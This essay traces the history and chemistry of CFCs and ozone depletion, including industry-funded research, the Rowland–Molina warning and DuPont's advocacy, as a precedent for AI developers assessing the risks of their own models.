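# The CFC case as a precedent for AI developers who assess the risks of their own models

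## What are CFCs, and why compare their makers with AI developers?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that chemical companies sold from the 1930s on for use in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. They turned out to destroy ozone, a form of oxygen high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a phase-out. The companies that made CFCs had their own chemists studying what happened to the gases, and they also had a large financial stake in the answer. AI companies whose researchers study the risks of their own models are in a similar position. Judging how similar is harder, and requires some chemistry and business history.

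### What CFCs were for and who made them

CFCs were developed to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators of the 1920s used fluids like ammonia, which is toxic, and even gasoline, and people got hurt. Thomas Midgley, who worked for the Frigidaire division of General Motors, invented CFCs as a replacement in 1929. Stephen Andersen, a former co-chair of the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, recounts this history in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021). The makers then looked for other markets and found them in insecticide sprays for soldiers in the Second World War, and later in household aerosols, solvents for electronics, foam, hospital sterilisation and asthma inhalers.

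Two compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, dominated the trade. The main producers made about 91 million pounds of the two in 1950 and 1.79 billion pounds in 1974, almost twenty times as much. These figures come from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), which an accounting firm compiled from the companies' answers without checking them. They are consistent with the 1.7 billion pounds that the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere's *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975) gave for 1973, though the task force may well have got its number from the same companies.

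Most of the gas went into products that released it quickly. In 1976 spray cans accounted for about 58% of the producers' sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12, refrigeration for 21% and foams for 15%. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) put the aerosol share even higher in Europe, at 70 to 80% of use. A spray can releases its propellant immediately, while a refrigerator holds its CFC until it leaks or is scrapped, but nearly all of the gas escapes eventually. The producers estimated that close to nine tenths of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made up to the end of 1974 had escaped by then.

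Twenty companies reported to the trade association, most of them American, western European or Japanese. They included Allied Chemical in the US, Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain and Hoechst in West Germany. The largest was DuPont, which sold its CFCs under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). CFCs were a bulk commodity and cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants near big markets and the largest producer had the advantage.

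CFC makers had a large business to defend, which Maxwell and Briscoe describe as worth a billion dollars a year. A DuPont spokesman gave a broader figure in 1975, saying that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. Because that figure came from a seller of CFCs and included all related industries, it can overstate how much money was at stake.

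### Why stability was the selling point and the problem

CFC molecules hardly react with anything at ground level. That made them safe to have in a kitchen, but it also means that nothing near the ground removes them. F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two University of California chemists, published the ozone warning in 1974. In *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001), they explain that most gases leave the air in one of three ways: sunlight breaks them up, rain dissolves them, or they oxidise. CFCs are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, they don't dissolve in water, and they don't react with the oxidising agents in the air. They therefore stay in the air until they rise high enough for harsher sunlight to break them up.

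CFCs leave the atmosphere slowly. The standard measure is atmospheric lifetime, the average time a molecule of a gas stays in the air before something destroys it. Rowland and Molina calculated lifetimes of about 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 for CFC-12. *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, a reference text from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives the current values as 52 and 102. The share of a single release that remains after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime. After one lifetime, 37% is left. After a century, the air still holds about 15% of the CFC-11 and 38% of the CFC-12.

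CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so the amount in the air would have kept rising even if the world had frozen emissions at the 1974 rate of about 444,000 tonnes a year. It would have levelled off only when yearly losses matched yearly emissions. That happens when the stock equals emissions multiplied by lifetime: 444,000 × 102, or roughly 45 million tonnes. Total emissions through the end of 1974 were a little over 4 million tonnes, so the stock would have grown more than tenfold under a freeze.

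### How a trace gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O3), while ordinary oxygen has two (O2). Most ozone is in the stratosphere, which starts between 8 and 16 km up, depending on latitude, and ends at around 50 km. Ultraviolet light there splits O2 into single oxygen atoms, and each atom joins another O2 to make ozone. Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light and splits back into O2 and O. The amount of ozone settles where production and loss balance, so anything that speeds up loss lowers the amount.

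CFCs reach this layer on ordinary air currents. They take their time about it: a molecule with a lifetime of decades will on average pass between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere several times before it breaks, according to NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*. Eventually ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off it. Up to this point the CFC has done nothing to ozone at all. The freed chlorine does the damage, in two reactions:

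Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own oxygen, and the chlorine is free again. Add the two lines together and Cl and ClO each appear on both sides, so they cancel:

O3 + O → 2 O2

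These reactions, which chemists call a catalytic cycle, destroy the ozone and use up a loose oxygen atom that could have formed more of it, but leave the chlorine atom unchanged.

Without the second reaction, each chlorine atom could destroy only one ozone molecule, and CFCs would have done little damage to the ozone layer. Chlorine from all sources peaked in 1993 at 3,660 parts per trillion of the air entering the stratosphere, while ozone is present at parts per million. One-for-one removal would have destroyed roughly one ozone molecule in a thousand. But a chlorine atom typically repeats the cycle thousands of times before it reacts with some other gas, and it may then be released and start again. During its stay in the stratosphere it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*. Susan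 Solomon, the atmospheric chemist in the Future of Life Institute interview, puts the number at hundreds of thousands, but the lower figure is backed by a formal scientific assessment. The process ends only when air carries the chlorine back down and rain washes it out.

Near the poles, chlorine can destroy ozone faster. In late winter, reactions on the surfaces of icy stratospheric clouds produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO), and two ClO molecules can then pair up. Returning sunlight breaks the pair apart and releases both chlorine atoms to attack ozone again. The net reaction is 2 O3 → 3 O2. This cycle doesn't need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there at that time of year, and at high ClO levels it can remove 2 to 3% of the ozone per day. Nobody had predicted this in 1974. When British scientists reported the Antarctic "ozone hole" in 1985, ozone there had already dropped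 by more than 30%, while forecasts had been for a drop of a few percent over a century.

### What ozone loss does

The ozone layer stops all of the most energetic ultraviolet light, UV-C, and part of the next band, UV-B. When ozone thins, more UV-B gets through. UV-B raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts and weakens their immune systems. It also harms crops and other land plants, single-celled organisms and aquatic ecosystems, according to NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?*

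In 1975 none of this was visible yet. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere estimated that CFCs had so far cut ozone by 0.5 to 1%, possibly 2%, and that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually cut it by about 7%. But because ozone varies naturally from day to day and year to year, the task force estimated that it would have to fall by 5 to 10%, and stay down for several years, before anyone could confidently blame human activity. Waiting for measured proof would therefore have meant waiting until most of the predicted damage had happened. The task force also expected losses to keep growing for about a decade after emissions stopped, and recovery to take a century or more.

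Observations now show that the ozone layer is recovering slowly. NOAA (2026) reported that this year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, nearly four decades after the treaty. Unusual weather was the main reason, and the hole would have been even larger if chlorine levels were as high as in 2000. Scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

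### The comparison with AI, and three claims to test

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, resembles DuPont in two ways. It employs many of the people best placed to find out what is wrong with its product, since they work with a model before anyone outside does and can run experiments that outsiders usually can't. It also earns its income from that product, so an alarming result is bad for business. Some developers now publish risk reports, in which they argue how likely their models are to cause severe harm. DuPont differed in that it also sold nylon and Lycra and could survive the loss of Freon, whereas a company that sells only AI models has no other product to rely on. Two university chemists could also work out the danger of CFCs without DuPont's permission, because the gas was in everyone's air, but outsiders need a developer's permission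 to study an unreleased model on its computers.

People who cite CFCs as a precedent for AI usually claim that the industry knew of the danger, that it paid to spread doubt, and that the world acted quickly anyway. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

1. The makers' scientists identified the hazard.
2. Industry money then bought doubt about it.
3. A treaty followed rapidly.

The claim that the makers' scientists "identified" the danger is wrong if it means that company chemists raised the alarm, because the published warning came from a university laboratory working under a contract with the US Atomic Energy Commission. Molina recalled learning later that other groups had already asked what happened to CFCs in the air and had decided there was nothing to worry about. It matters whether company chemists saw the danger and kept quiet, or looked and missed it. If they missed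 it, the worry for AI is less about secrecy than about whether a developer's own experts will ask the right question.

Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other producers put about $3–5 million into a multiyear programme of academic research on the ozone theory. They also report that, while it ran, DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years until the science was clearer. DuPont may have been buying time, or it may have wanted to know the answer and preferred not to lose a business while it waited. To tell which, we would need to know who picked the researchers, whether they could publish results the funders disliked, and what the funders did when such results came in.

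The treaty came thirteen years after the 1974 paper but only two after the report of the ozone hole, so whether it was rapid depends on which date one counts from. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests did much to shape it, because limits on CFCs were likely to create a market for higher-priced substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. If they are right, getting a treaty that fast may take a leading producer with something else to sell, as well as good science and a frightening discovery.

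## What did the makers' chemists find before the 1974 warning?

The makers' scientists identified only part of the hazard. By early 1974, chemists employed or paid by the industry had worked out that CFCs were building up in the air, that reactions near the ground didn't destroy them, and that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would eventually knock chlorine off them. These findings made up most of the argument that Rowland and Molina published in June 1974. But the chemists hadn't worked out that the chlorine would destroy ozone. They expected the chlorine to end up harmlessly in the sea.

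### The 3M memo

Hugh Bryce, who worked in the chemical division of the American manufacturer 3M, gives the best view of how a company chemist thought about the problem. In *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons*, Bryce (1971) answered a colleague's memo and took up the thesis of a "Dr. Libby" that fluorocarbons have "no natural sink", meaning that nothing in nature takes them out of the air. If that were true, CFCs would build up for as long as anyone made them.

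Bryce's memo is almost certainly dated 13 September 1971. Its heading has the words "your memo" just before "Sept. 13, 1971", so the date could be misread as that of the memo he was answering. But Ling (1971), in *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons*, commented on a draft of Bryce's report on 31 August on behalf of 3M's pollution-control department, and Bryce adopted several of Ling's suggestions, such as limiting the definition to "stable or inert" compounds. Bryce can't have been drafting a reply in August to something a colleague wrote in mid-September. A second copy of the memo also has what looks like a September "received" stamp.

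3M was not a leading CFC producer. Bryce put world output of CFC propellants and refrigerants at 2,000 million pounds a year and 3M's own fluorochemical output at 2.2 million, nearly all of it fibre treatments and surfactants. *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry* (Hamilton, 1963), a survey by a DuPont researcher, listed four American makers of CFC-11 and CFC-12: DuPont, Allied Chemical, Pennsalt and Union Carbide. It listed 3M only as a maker of other fluorine compounds. Bryce's memo is therefore good evidence of what a well-informed industrial chemist would have thought in 1971, but weaker evidence of what DuPont knew.

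Bryce could think of four ways for the gases to leave the air. The ocean might dissolve a very small amount. Gamma radiation might break up the molecules, though perhaps not enough to matter. Lightning could also break them up, which he called "quite significant". Ultraviolet light would probably strip off the chlorine in the upper atmosphere, and ozone would react with whatever was left. The end products would be carbon dioxide, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride.

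Nearly three years before Rowland and Molina's paper, he correctly identified the part of the atmosphere where CFCs release chlorine. But he described ozone, like lightning, as helping to destroy the CFCs, and didn't ask what would happen to the ozone. He concluded that the combined significance of these natural processes "has not been determined", and didn't propose any work to determine it.

### A small number that looked safe

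Bryce also estimated how thinly CFCs would spread. He calculated that a year's production would make about 6 billion cubic feet of gas, and assumed it would mix into a layer of air one mile thick around the earth, with a volume of 2 × 10¹⁹ cubic feet. A year's production would then add one part in about 3 billion, and at that rate the concentration would reach one part per million after 3,000 years.

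In his conclusions, the one-mile layer became "the earth's atmosphere", which holds a great deal more air. The calculation for the whole atmosphere, treating all the gas as CFC-12, goes like this:

- 2,000 million pounds is 907 million kg. At 0.121 kg per mole, that is 7.5 × 10⁹ moles of CFC.
- The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kg. At 0.029 kg per mole, that is 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air.
- Dividing the CFC by the air gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or 40 parts per trillion a year.

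Bryce's figure was therefore about eight times too high. Most of the error comes from the one-mile depth, since the whole atmosphere would be about five miles thick if it were all as dense as it is at ground level. At 40 parts per trillion a year, CFCs would take 25,000 years to reach one part per million. The corrected figure makes CFCs look even safer, so the arithmetic error does not explain why Bryce misjudged the risk.

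Judging the risk by concentration is sensible if the worry is poisoning. Bryce described CFCs as relatively non-toxic, though he noted that the data covered only short exposures, and nobody was going to breathe a harmful dose at parts per trillion. He reasoned similarly about fluorocarbon acids that might leach from landfills into drinking water, which he thought were no real concern "in view of the dilution factors involved".

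A chemist who considered ozone but not catalysis would also have found the number reassuring. Each CFC-11 molecule carries three chlorine atoms and each CFC-12 molecule two, so 40 parts per trillion of CFC contains about 100 parts per trillion of chlorine. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, air with one part per million of ozone would lose one ozone molecule in 10,000. A chemist who expected the chlorine to turn straight into hydrogen chloride had no reason to multiply that loss by several thousand to account for catalysis.

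### What the industry programme learned

The CFC industry was by then paying for outside research. Richard Ward, a DuPont research associate who handled liaison on toxicology and environmental effects, described the work in a 1976 talk to a cosmetics trade audience, *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*. He said that industry had initiated and funded a programme between 1970 and 1974 to determine the environmental impact of fluorocarbons. Ward was also defending the continued use of CFC propellants in the talk, so his account is probably flattering, but the programme he described still reached the wrong answer.

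James Lovelock, an independent English scientist, made the programme's most important measurements. He had designed the electron capture detector, which can pick out a few molecules of a gas among a trillion molecules of air. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, a teaching text, Lovelock used it in 1970 and found CFCs in air that had just crossed the Atlantic to western Ireland. Rowland (1985), in *Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere*, credits him with showing the following year that CFC-11 was everywhere in the lower atmosphere. On a research ship sailing between Britain and Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, Lovelock measured from a few to 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

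Lovelock was pleased with CFCs as tracers. Only industrial countries released them and they seemed never to change, so a meteorologist could use them to tell where a mass of air had come from. Their stability also persuaded him that they were harmless, and when he published the results in *Nature* in 1973, he wrote that the compounds' presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

In 1971 Lovelock met Ray McCarthy, who ran DuPont's CFC laboratory. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science, they compared Lovelock's estimate of the tonnage in the air with McCarthy's estimate of the tonnage that had ever escaped, and were surprised to find the two about the same. Ward is a little more careful, saying the concentrations were comparable to the estimated releases but lower. Either result suggested that very little had happened to the gas since it escaped.

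That was true but less informative than it sounds. CFC production grew by about 13% a year between 1950 and 1974, so most of the gas in the air had been emitted recently. If emissions grow at a steady rate g and the gas has an atmospheric lifetime τ, yearly losses are the stock divided by τ, and the share of all past emissions still in the air is g/(g + 1/τ). With g at 0.124 a year and the modern lifetimes of 52 and 102 years, this gives 87% for CFC-11 and 93% for CFC-12. The air would therefore have held about nine tenths of everything emitted even though the stratosphere was destroying CFCs at its full natural rate. To notice the missing tenth, Lovelock and McCarthy would have needed two estimates that were both accurate to within a few percent.

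It is hard to say how much credit the companies deserve for these measurements. Ward includes them in the industry's programme, but Lovelock designed the detector in the late 1950s, long before the programme began. Neither Ward nor the Lawrence Hall of Science says who paid for the Irish measurements or the work on the ship. It seems fair to accept Ward's word that the industry had paid for some of Lovelock's work on CFCs by 1974, but not to conclude that it paid for the discovery.

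DuPont's role as organiser is also unclear. According to some accounts, the company called the other producers together in 1972. Ward worked for DuPont and would have had good reason to mention this, but he credits only "industry" and describes no such meeting. McCarthy's conversation with Lovelock does show that someone senior at DuPont was interested by 1971.

In one of the industry's other two projects, two researchers at the University of California, Riverside, whom Ward names as Taylor and Pitts, tested CFCs in smog chemistry. They found that CFCs didn't affect smog formation and that smog reactions didn't destroy CFCs. This was reassuring about cities, but it also ruled out one more way for CFCs to leave the lower atmosphere. In the other project, a Dr Sandorfy at the University of Montreal found that very energetic ultraviolet light, which CFCs would meet only in the stratosphere,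 could break them apart.

By early 1974, the industry programme's scientists understood that CFCs were long-lived, could reach the stratosphere and could release free chlorine. Ward reports that they expected the chlorine atoms to turn into chloride and eventually return to the oceans, which already contain plenty of it. The impact on the environment "appeared negligible".

Molina had a lower opinion of the light experiments. In *Mario J. Molina*, an oral history, Molina (2013) recalled that the industry had funded a spectroscopist (a chemist who studies how molecules absorb light) who specialised in extremely short wavelengths. He couldn't remember the name, but the description fits Sandorfy. Molina said these were the wrong wavelengths because CFCs in the stratosphere are exposed to a different range of light. An experiment at the wrong wavelengths can show that light can break the molecule,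 but not how high the molecule must rise before this happens or how long it will take. Molina was speaking forty years later about work he had heard of only after doing his own, so his memory shouldn't carry too much weight. His account does agree with Ward's that the industry had found that light breaks up CFCs and felt reassured anyway.

### How Molina and Rowland took the next step

Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements in January 1972, when Lester Machta reported them in a lecture at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Rowland, a radiochemist, first thought that a new compound had turned up in the air and something must eventually happen to it. Rowland (1987), in *Atmospheric Chemistry*, recalled proposing the question in 1973 to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had sponsored his laboratory since 1956. His contract left him considerable freedom over what to study. Molina arrived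 that year with a doctorate from Berkeley, where he had worked with chemical lasers. He chose the CFCs from a list of projects Rowland offered him.

Neither Molina nor Rowland knew much about the atmosphere. Molina said of the project that "we're both beginners". They considered each way the gases could be removed from the atmosphere and ruled out all but ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. Molina then measured the compounds' ultraviolet spectra himself, which he called a very easy experiment, and learned enough about atmospheric models to calculate how long the gases would take to rise and break down.

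At this point they knew little more than the industry's scientists did, and they too expected the chlorine to return to the earth's surface in some other molecule. But Molina wanted to look at the whole cycle for the sake of completeness, so he asked, "But is there something in between?" The chlorine would meet ozone on its way back down.

According to the Lawrence Hall of Science, Molina and Rowland first estimated that the ozone loss would be negligible because so little CFC reached the stratosphere. Bryce had offered the same reassurance. They abandoned the estimate when they saw that the reactions formed a catalytic cycle, and then calculated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules.

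Earlier work on a different gas made them readier to believe this. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch scientist, had shown that nitrogen oxides help control the natural amount of ozone, even at parts per billion. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, had warned that exhaust from supersonic aircraft might add more nitrogen oxides. Molina could therefore compare his chlorine with a natural catalyst, and he found that the amounts were similar. He remembered thinking, "I can't believe it, but it is something that might matter."

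Rowland and Molina learned afterwards that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had thought of the same catalytic reactions, in which chlorine destroys ozone, several months earlier. Cicerone and Stolarski were worried about chlorine from the space shuttle and volcanoes, and hadn't connected it with CFCs. So for a while, one group of scientists knew that CFCs would put chlorine in the stratosphere and another knew what chlorine would do there, while Molina and Rowland knew both.

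Molina and Rowland took the result to Johnston and Crutzen, who accepted it at once. The pair offered to publish with Johnston, but he declined, saying the finding was theirs. *Nature* took months to process the paper, apparently because the editors didn't know whom to ask to review it. Molina later learned that one reviewer was an expert on chlorine chemistry but not an atmospheric scientist.

### Why did the industry's scientists miss it?

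The documents best support the explanation that the industry was looking for the wrong hazards. People had judged refrigerants by their toxicity and flammability, and CFCs did very well on both. Hamilton describes how the General Motors team found them by plotting toxicity, flammability and boiling point on a chart of the elements, and how Midgley introduced CFC-12 to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and putting out a candle with it. By the 1970s smog was also a concern, so the industry tested for that too. Ling, who was reading Bryce's draft for 3M's pollution-control department, commented on landfills, incinerators and drinking water, but not on the atmosphere.

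Libby's question was better than these because it was at least about where the gas would go. But someone worried that CFCs have no sink would take the discovery that sunlight destroys them as good news, and would naturally stop investigating. Bryce listed ultraviolet light among the processes that might clean the air, while Molina and Rowland put the same "stratospheric sink" in the title of their paper as the source of the danger.

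Lack of expertise partly explains why the industry's chemists missed the problem, though probably less than one would think. They were not stratospheric scientists, but neither were Molina and Rowland, and Molina's experiments were cheap and easy. Molina had the advantage of knowing about Crutzen's and Johnston's work and being able to talk to them, but the industry could have consulted the same people. Ward mentions that a federal programme on supersonic aircraft ran at the same time as the industry's programme and produced the speculation about chlorine and ozone. He doesn't describe any contact between the two.

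How harshly one should judge this depends partly on the date. In 1971 the chlorine cycle was not yet in the literature, and it would be unreasonable to blame Bryce for failing to work it out himself. By early 1974 Cicerone and Stolarski had worked it out, while the industry's scientists recognized that chlorine atoms were released in the stratosphere but still assumed they ended up in the ocean. That is harder to excuse, although they were only months behind.

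None of these documents shows anyone seeing the danger and hiding it, or steering research away from ozone. 3M earned little or nothing from CFCs, and Bryce missed the danger anyway. He still had some conflict of interest, because 3M sold other fluorine compounds that last even longer and stood to benefit if dilution made them harmless. Lovelock had no employer and was more confident than Bryce that there was no hazard, though if Ward is right, the industry was paying for some of his work. Molina also heard about other groups that had looked into CFCs and found nothing to worry about. So many people with such different amounts of money at stake made the same mistake that money is unlikely to explain most of it.

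Money could still have influenced when the industry stopped looking. For a company selling CFCs, it was convenient to stop at the conclusion that the chlorine comes off and washes into the sea. Rowland and Molina had no product to protect and a contract that let them keep going, so they worked on the unexplained gap in the chlorine's journey. This explanation fits everything Bryce and Ward wrote, but so does the possibility that the industry's scientists just didn't think to look further. DuPont's letters and minutes from 1970 to 1974 could show which explanation is right, if they record which studies its scientists proposed and which ones the company turned down.

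## Did industry research from 1974 to 1985 test the warning or delay action?

Industry research both tested the warning and delayed action. After Rowland and Molina published their warning in June 1974, the CFC makers paid for several of the best available tests of it, and most of the results supported it. Meanwhile, DuPont and its allies argued against immediate limits on CFCs mainly on the grounds that the research was unfinished. Their request for two more years was reasonable in 1976, but it was much harder to defend when they repeated it in 1980, after the official estimate of ozone loss had doubled.

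### What the research money bought

The makers already had a small research programme when the warning came out, and they quickly enlarged it. Ward, the DuPont research associate, said in 1976 that the industry had spent over $1.5 million on the work in 1975 and expected to spend more than $5 million over three years. A year earlier the makers had told the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere to expect $3.75–5 million. The US Department of Commerce spent $1.125 million on related stratospheric research in the 1975 financial year, so the industry was a major funder of a small field. The companies could easily afford the $1.5 million, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per pound of the 1.79 billion pounds of CFC-11 and CFC-12 they made in 1974.

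Nineteen manufacturers funded the programme, and the trade association for US chemical manufacturers administered it. The makers' technical panel chose the projects, and university scientists did much of the work. The panel planned to ask several atmospheric modellers to comment on the programme's scope. One aim was to find out whether chlorine atoms might end up in "stable, harmless substances", the result a CFC maker would hope for. But the panel also wanted to measure chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, and the federal task force ranked instruments for this first on its own list of gaps. A neutral funder would probably have chosen many of the same projects.

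Chlorine monoxide is a link in the catalytic cycle, so the theory would be wrong if the stratosphere contained none. Frank Bower described the panel's response in a 1979 talk on its programme, printed in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Proceedings of the Conference on Methyl Chloroform and Other Halocarbon Pollutants* (1980). In 1975 the panel funded a method for detecting the compound. The method uses nitric oxide to remove the oxygen (ClO + NO → Cl + NO2), then light of a wavelength that makes the freed chlorine atoms glow.

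On 28 July 1976, James Anderson of the University of Michigan sent a chlorine-detecting instrument up by balloon from Palestine, Texas, and let it fall by parachute from about 43 km. CFC makers had helped to pay for the work. Anderson found both chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide, in about the ratio that the models predicted, which was evidence that chlorine was present and reacting in the stratosphere. He reported this seven weeks later at a meeting in Logan, Utah. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *International Conference on Problems Related to the Stratosphere* (1977) contains the meeting's papers and debates.

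The companies also shared their production figures, which outsiders needed to repeat Lovelock and McCarthy's comparison of the amount of gas in the air with the amount released. The first figures were too low. In October 1975 Rowland calculated that the air held more CFC-11 than the companies had reported releasing, and the trade association later raised its figure. Using the corrected figure and allowing only for losses in the stratosphere, Rowland calculated that the air should have held 2.4 to 2.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in September 1975. He estimated from measurements that it held 2.36 million tonnes, which suggested that other processes had removed almost none.

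J. Peter Jesson of DuPont made the same kind of comparison at Logan and got a very different answer. Jesson concluded that something in the lower atmosphere, known as a sink, was removing CFCs, with a lifetime of 15 to 20 years. Without a sink, his model gave an eventual ozone loss of 7.2%, close to other people's results. Including chlorine nitrate, a newly recognised compound, reduced the loss to 4.5%, and adding the sink reduced it further to about 1.5%. Jesson thought that air mixed upward faster than this version of the model assumed. With faster mixing, the lifetime was about 50 years and the ozone loss was 2%.

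No such sink existed. The accepted lifetimes of 52 and 102 years account for all removal processes together, so no single process can be removing either gas within 20 years. Some of the industry's own data already suggested this. In June 1976 Washington State University and the trade association flew a Learjet from 80° north to 60° south and found only 10 to 12% less CFC in the southern hemisphere than in the northern. Rowland had assumed 20% less. Using the smaller difference in his calculation raises the estimated amount in the air to about 2.48 million tonnes, which leaves no missing gas to explain.

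The panel then paid for a better test, the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment. Its four stations, in Ireland, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, were in full operation by the second quarter of 1978. They measured how fast the concentration of each gas was rising, and the scientists compared that with the rise expected from the manufacturers' release figures. Bower said the measurements would detect an atmospheric lifetime of 10 years within three years, and one of 20 years within about five.

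The evidence that industry paid for the experiment is Bower's account. He spoke for the funder, but in front of Rowland and other specialists who could have corrected him, so his account seems safe to believe. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) confirms the dates, the four stations and the use of industry emissions data. The network's successors have kept measuring and now track the gases that the Montreal Protocol restricts.

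### How much of the doubt was real?

Chlorine nitrate was a real problem for the theory. It forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide:

ClO + NO2 + M → ClONO2 + M

M is any other molecule, which carries off the spare energy. While chlorine and nitrogen dioxide are bound together in chlorine nitrate, neither can destroy ozone through its own catalytic cycle. The early models had left this compound out. Sunlight breaks it apart again, so its effect on ozone depended on how much chlorine it held at any one time.

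Ward told his audience in mid-1976 that the new chemistry tended to short-circuit the chain reaction. Rowland took it seriously too. New Statesman (2012) recounts that CFCs' defenders raised the idea, and that Rowland then announced that his ozone loss estimates had been 20 to 30% too pessimistic, before thoroughly checking the results or submitting them for review. The magazine partly blames this for the long wait for a ban, which seems harsh. Rowland should have checked first, but a scientist who finds an error that helps his opponents ought to say so, and the direct delay was a few months. The US National Academy of Sciences had planned to publish its assessment around April 1976, but postponed it until September to deal with the new chemistry.

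By then the effect of chlorine nitrate was clearer. Rowland showed calculations at Logan in which it protected ozone between 20 and 30 km up but made almost no difference at around 40 km, where chlorine still destroyed much of the ozone. DuPont and its critics were working together fairly well on the laboratory facts. Jesson reported that the company had repeated Rowland and Molina's measurements of how chlorine nitrate absorbs light, and that the two sets of data were in "excellent agreement".

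In 1976 the Academy estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20%. The true figure might be 13 points higher than the best guess but only 5 points lower, so the uncertainty was at least as good a reason to worry as to relax.

In 1979 the Academy raised its estimate to 16%, largely because chemists had found that one reaction, HO2 + NO → OH + NO2, was 30 to 40 times faster than they had believed. A faster reaction makes more OH, which releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride (OH + HCl → Cl + H2O), one of the compounds that keep chlorine from destroying ozone. Later revisions to other reaction rates lowered the estimates. Maxwell and Briscoe give the figure in the Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports as 2–4%.

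Within seven years, the official forecast more than doubled and then fell by at least three-quarters. A manager who read only those reports could honestly have thought that the science was unsettled. But none of the forecasts included the reactions on polar clouds that were about to open the ozone hole. Chlorine nitrate, which had reassured people in 1976, turned out to be one of the main sources of the chlorine that those reactions release.

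Some of the doubters were not CFC producers. Lovelock, whose measurements had started the inquiry, asked for a "bit of British caution" and thought Rowland and Molina had a "missionary" zeal for a ban. At Logan he argued that there was no good evidence that small changes in ultraviolet light were harmful, and he complained that people kept selecting evidence for one side. The industry had paid for some of his earlier work, if Ward is right, but his views were too odd and too much his own to have come from a trade association.

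### How the panel read its own results

Bower's 1979 talk shows how the panel's research became an argument for waiting. Anderson's later flights had found as much as 8 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide in summer, more than all the chlorine that should have been in the stratosphere, while ozone at the same places looked normal. Bower said that if the measurements held up, one possible conclusion was that chlorine does not deplete ozone.

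A simpler explanation was that the reading of 8 parts per billion was wrong, because one chlorine compound can't exceed the total for all of them. Chlorine from all sources peaked in 1993 at less than 4 parts per billion, so 8 can't have been typical of the stratosphere in the 1970s. Bower acknowledged that the measurements might be flawed. He also said that the panel was paying for more of them, which was the right response.

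Bower and Rowland then argued about whether the ozone loss should already be visible. Bower said that models predicted a loss of about 2% so far, and that a statistical method able to detect a loss of 1.56% had found no trend. Rowland replied that the method could detect a 1.56% loss only if it happened over six years, or 0.26% a year. The predicted 2% had built up over about 25 years, an average of 0.08% a year. No model that Rowland had seen recently showed the loss reaching 0.26% a year yet.

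Rowland was right, and the point mattered more widely. According to a campaign paper called *Du Pont*, the company declared in the same year that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". That was true, but one would expect the same at that stage if the theory was correct.

### Advertisements and a pledge

The industry's spending on persuasion is much less clear than its spending on research. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's public relations campaign well financed but give no sum, so one can't say which was larger.

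In 1975 DuPont ran a full-page advertisement with the headline "You Want the Ozone Question Answered One Way or Another. So Does DuPont." In it, the company warned against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an article by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. In an advertisement in the New York Times of 30 June 1975, probably the same one, DuPont said that if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds."

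This was an unusual promise for a company to make about one of its best-known products, but DuPont didn't say how much ozone loss would count as a hazard, whether a prediction could be evidence or only a measurement, or who would decide. The wording also varied. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a 1975 version that required "credible research" and a "significant threat to health or the environment". At Logan a year later, Robert Reichert, who ran government affairs in DuPont's legal department, said the CFC producers as a group had offered to "adjust production" as far as the hazard required, which is a very different commitment from stopping it.

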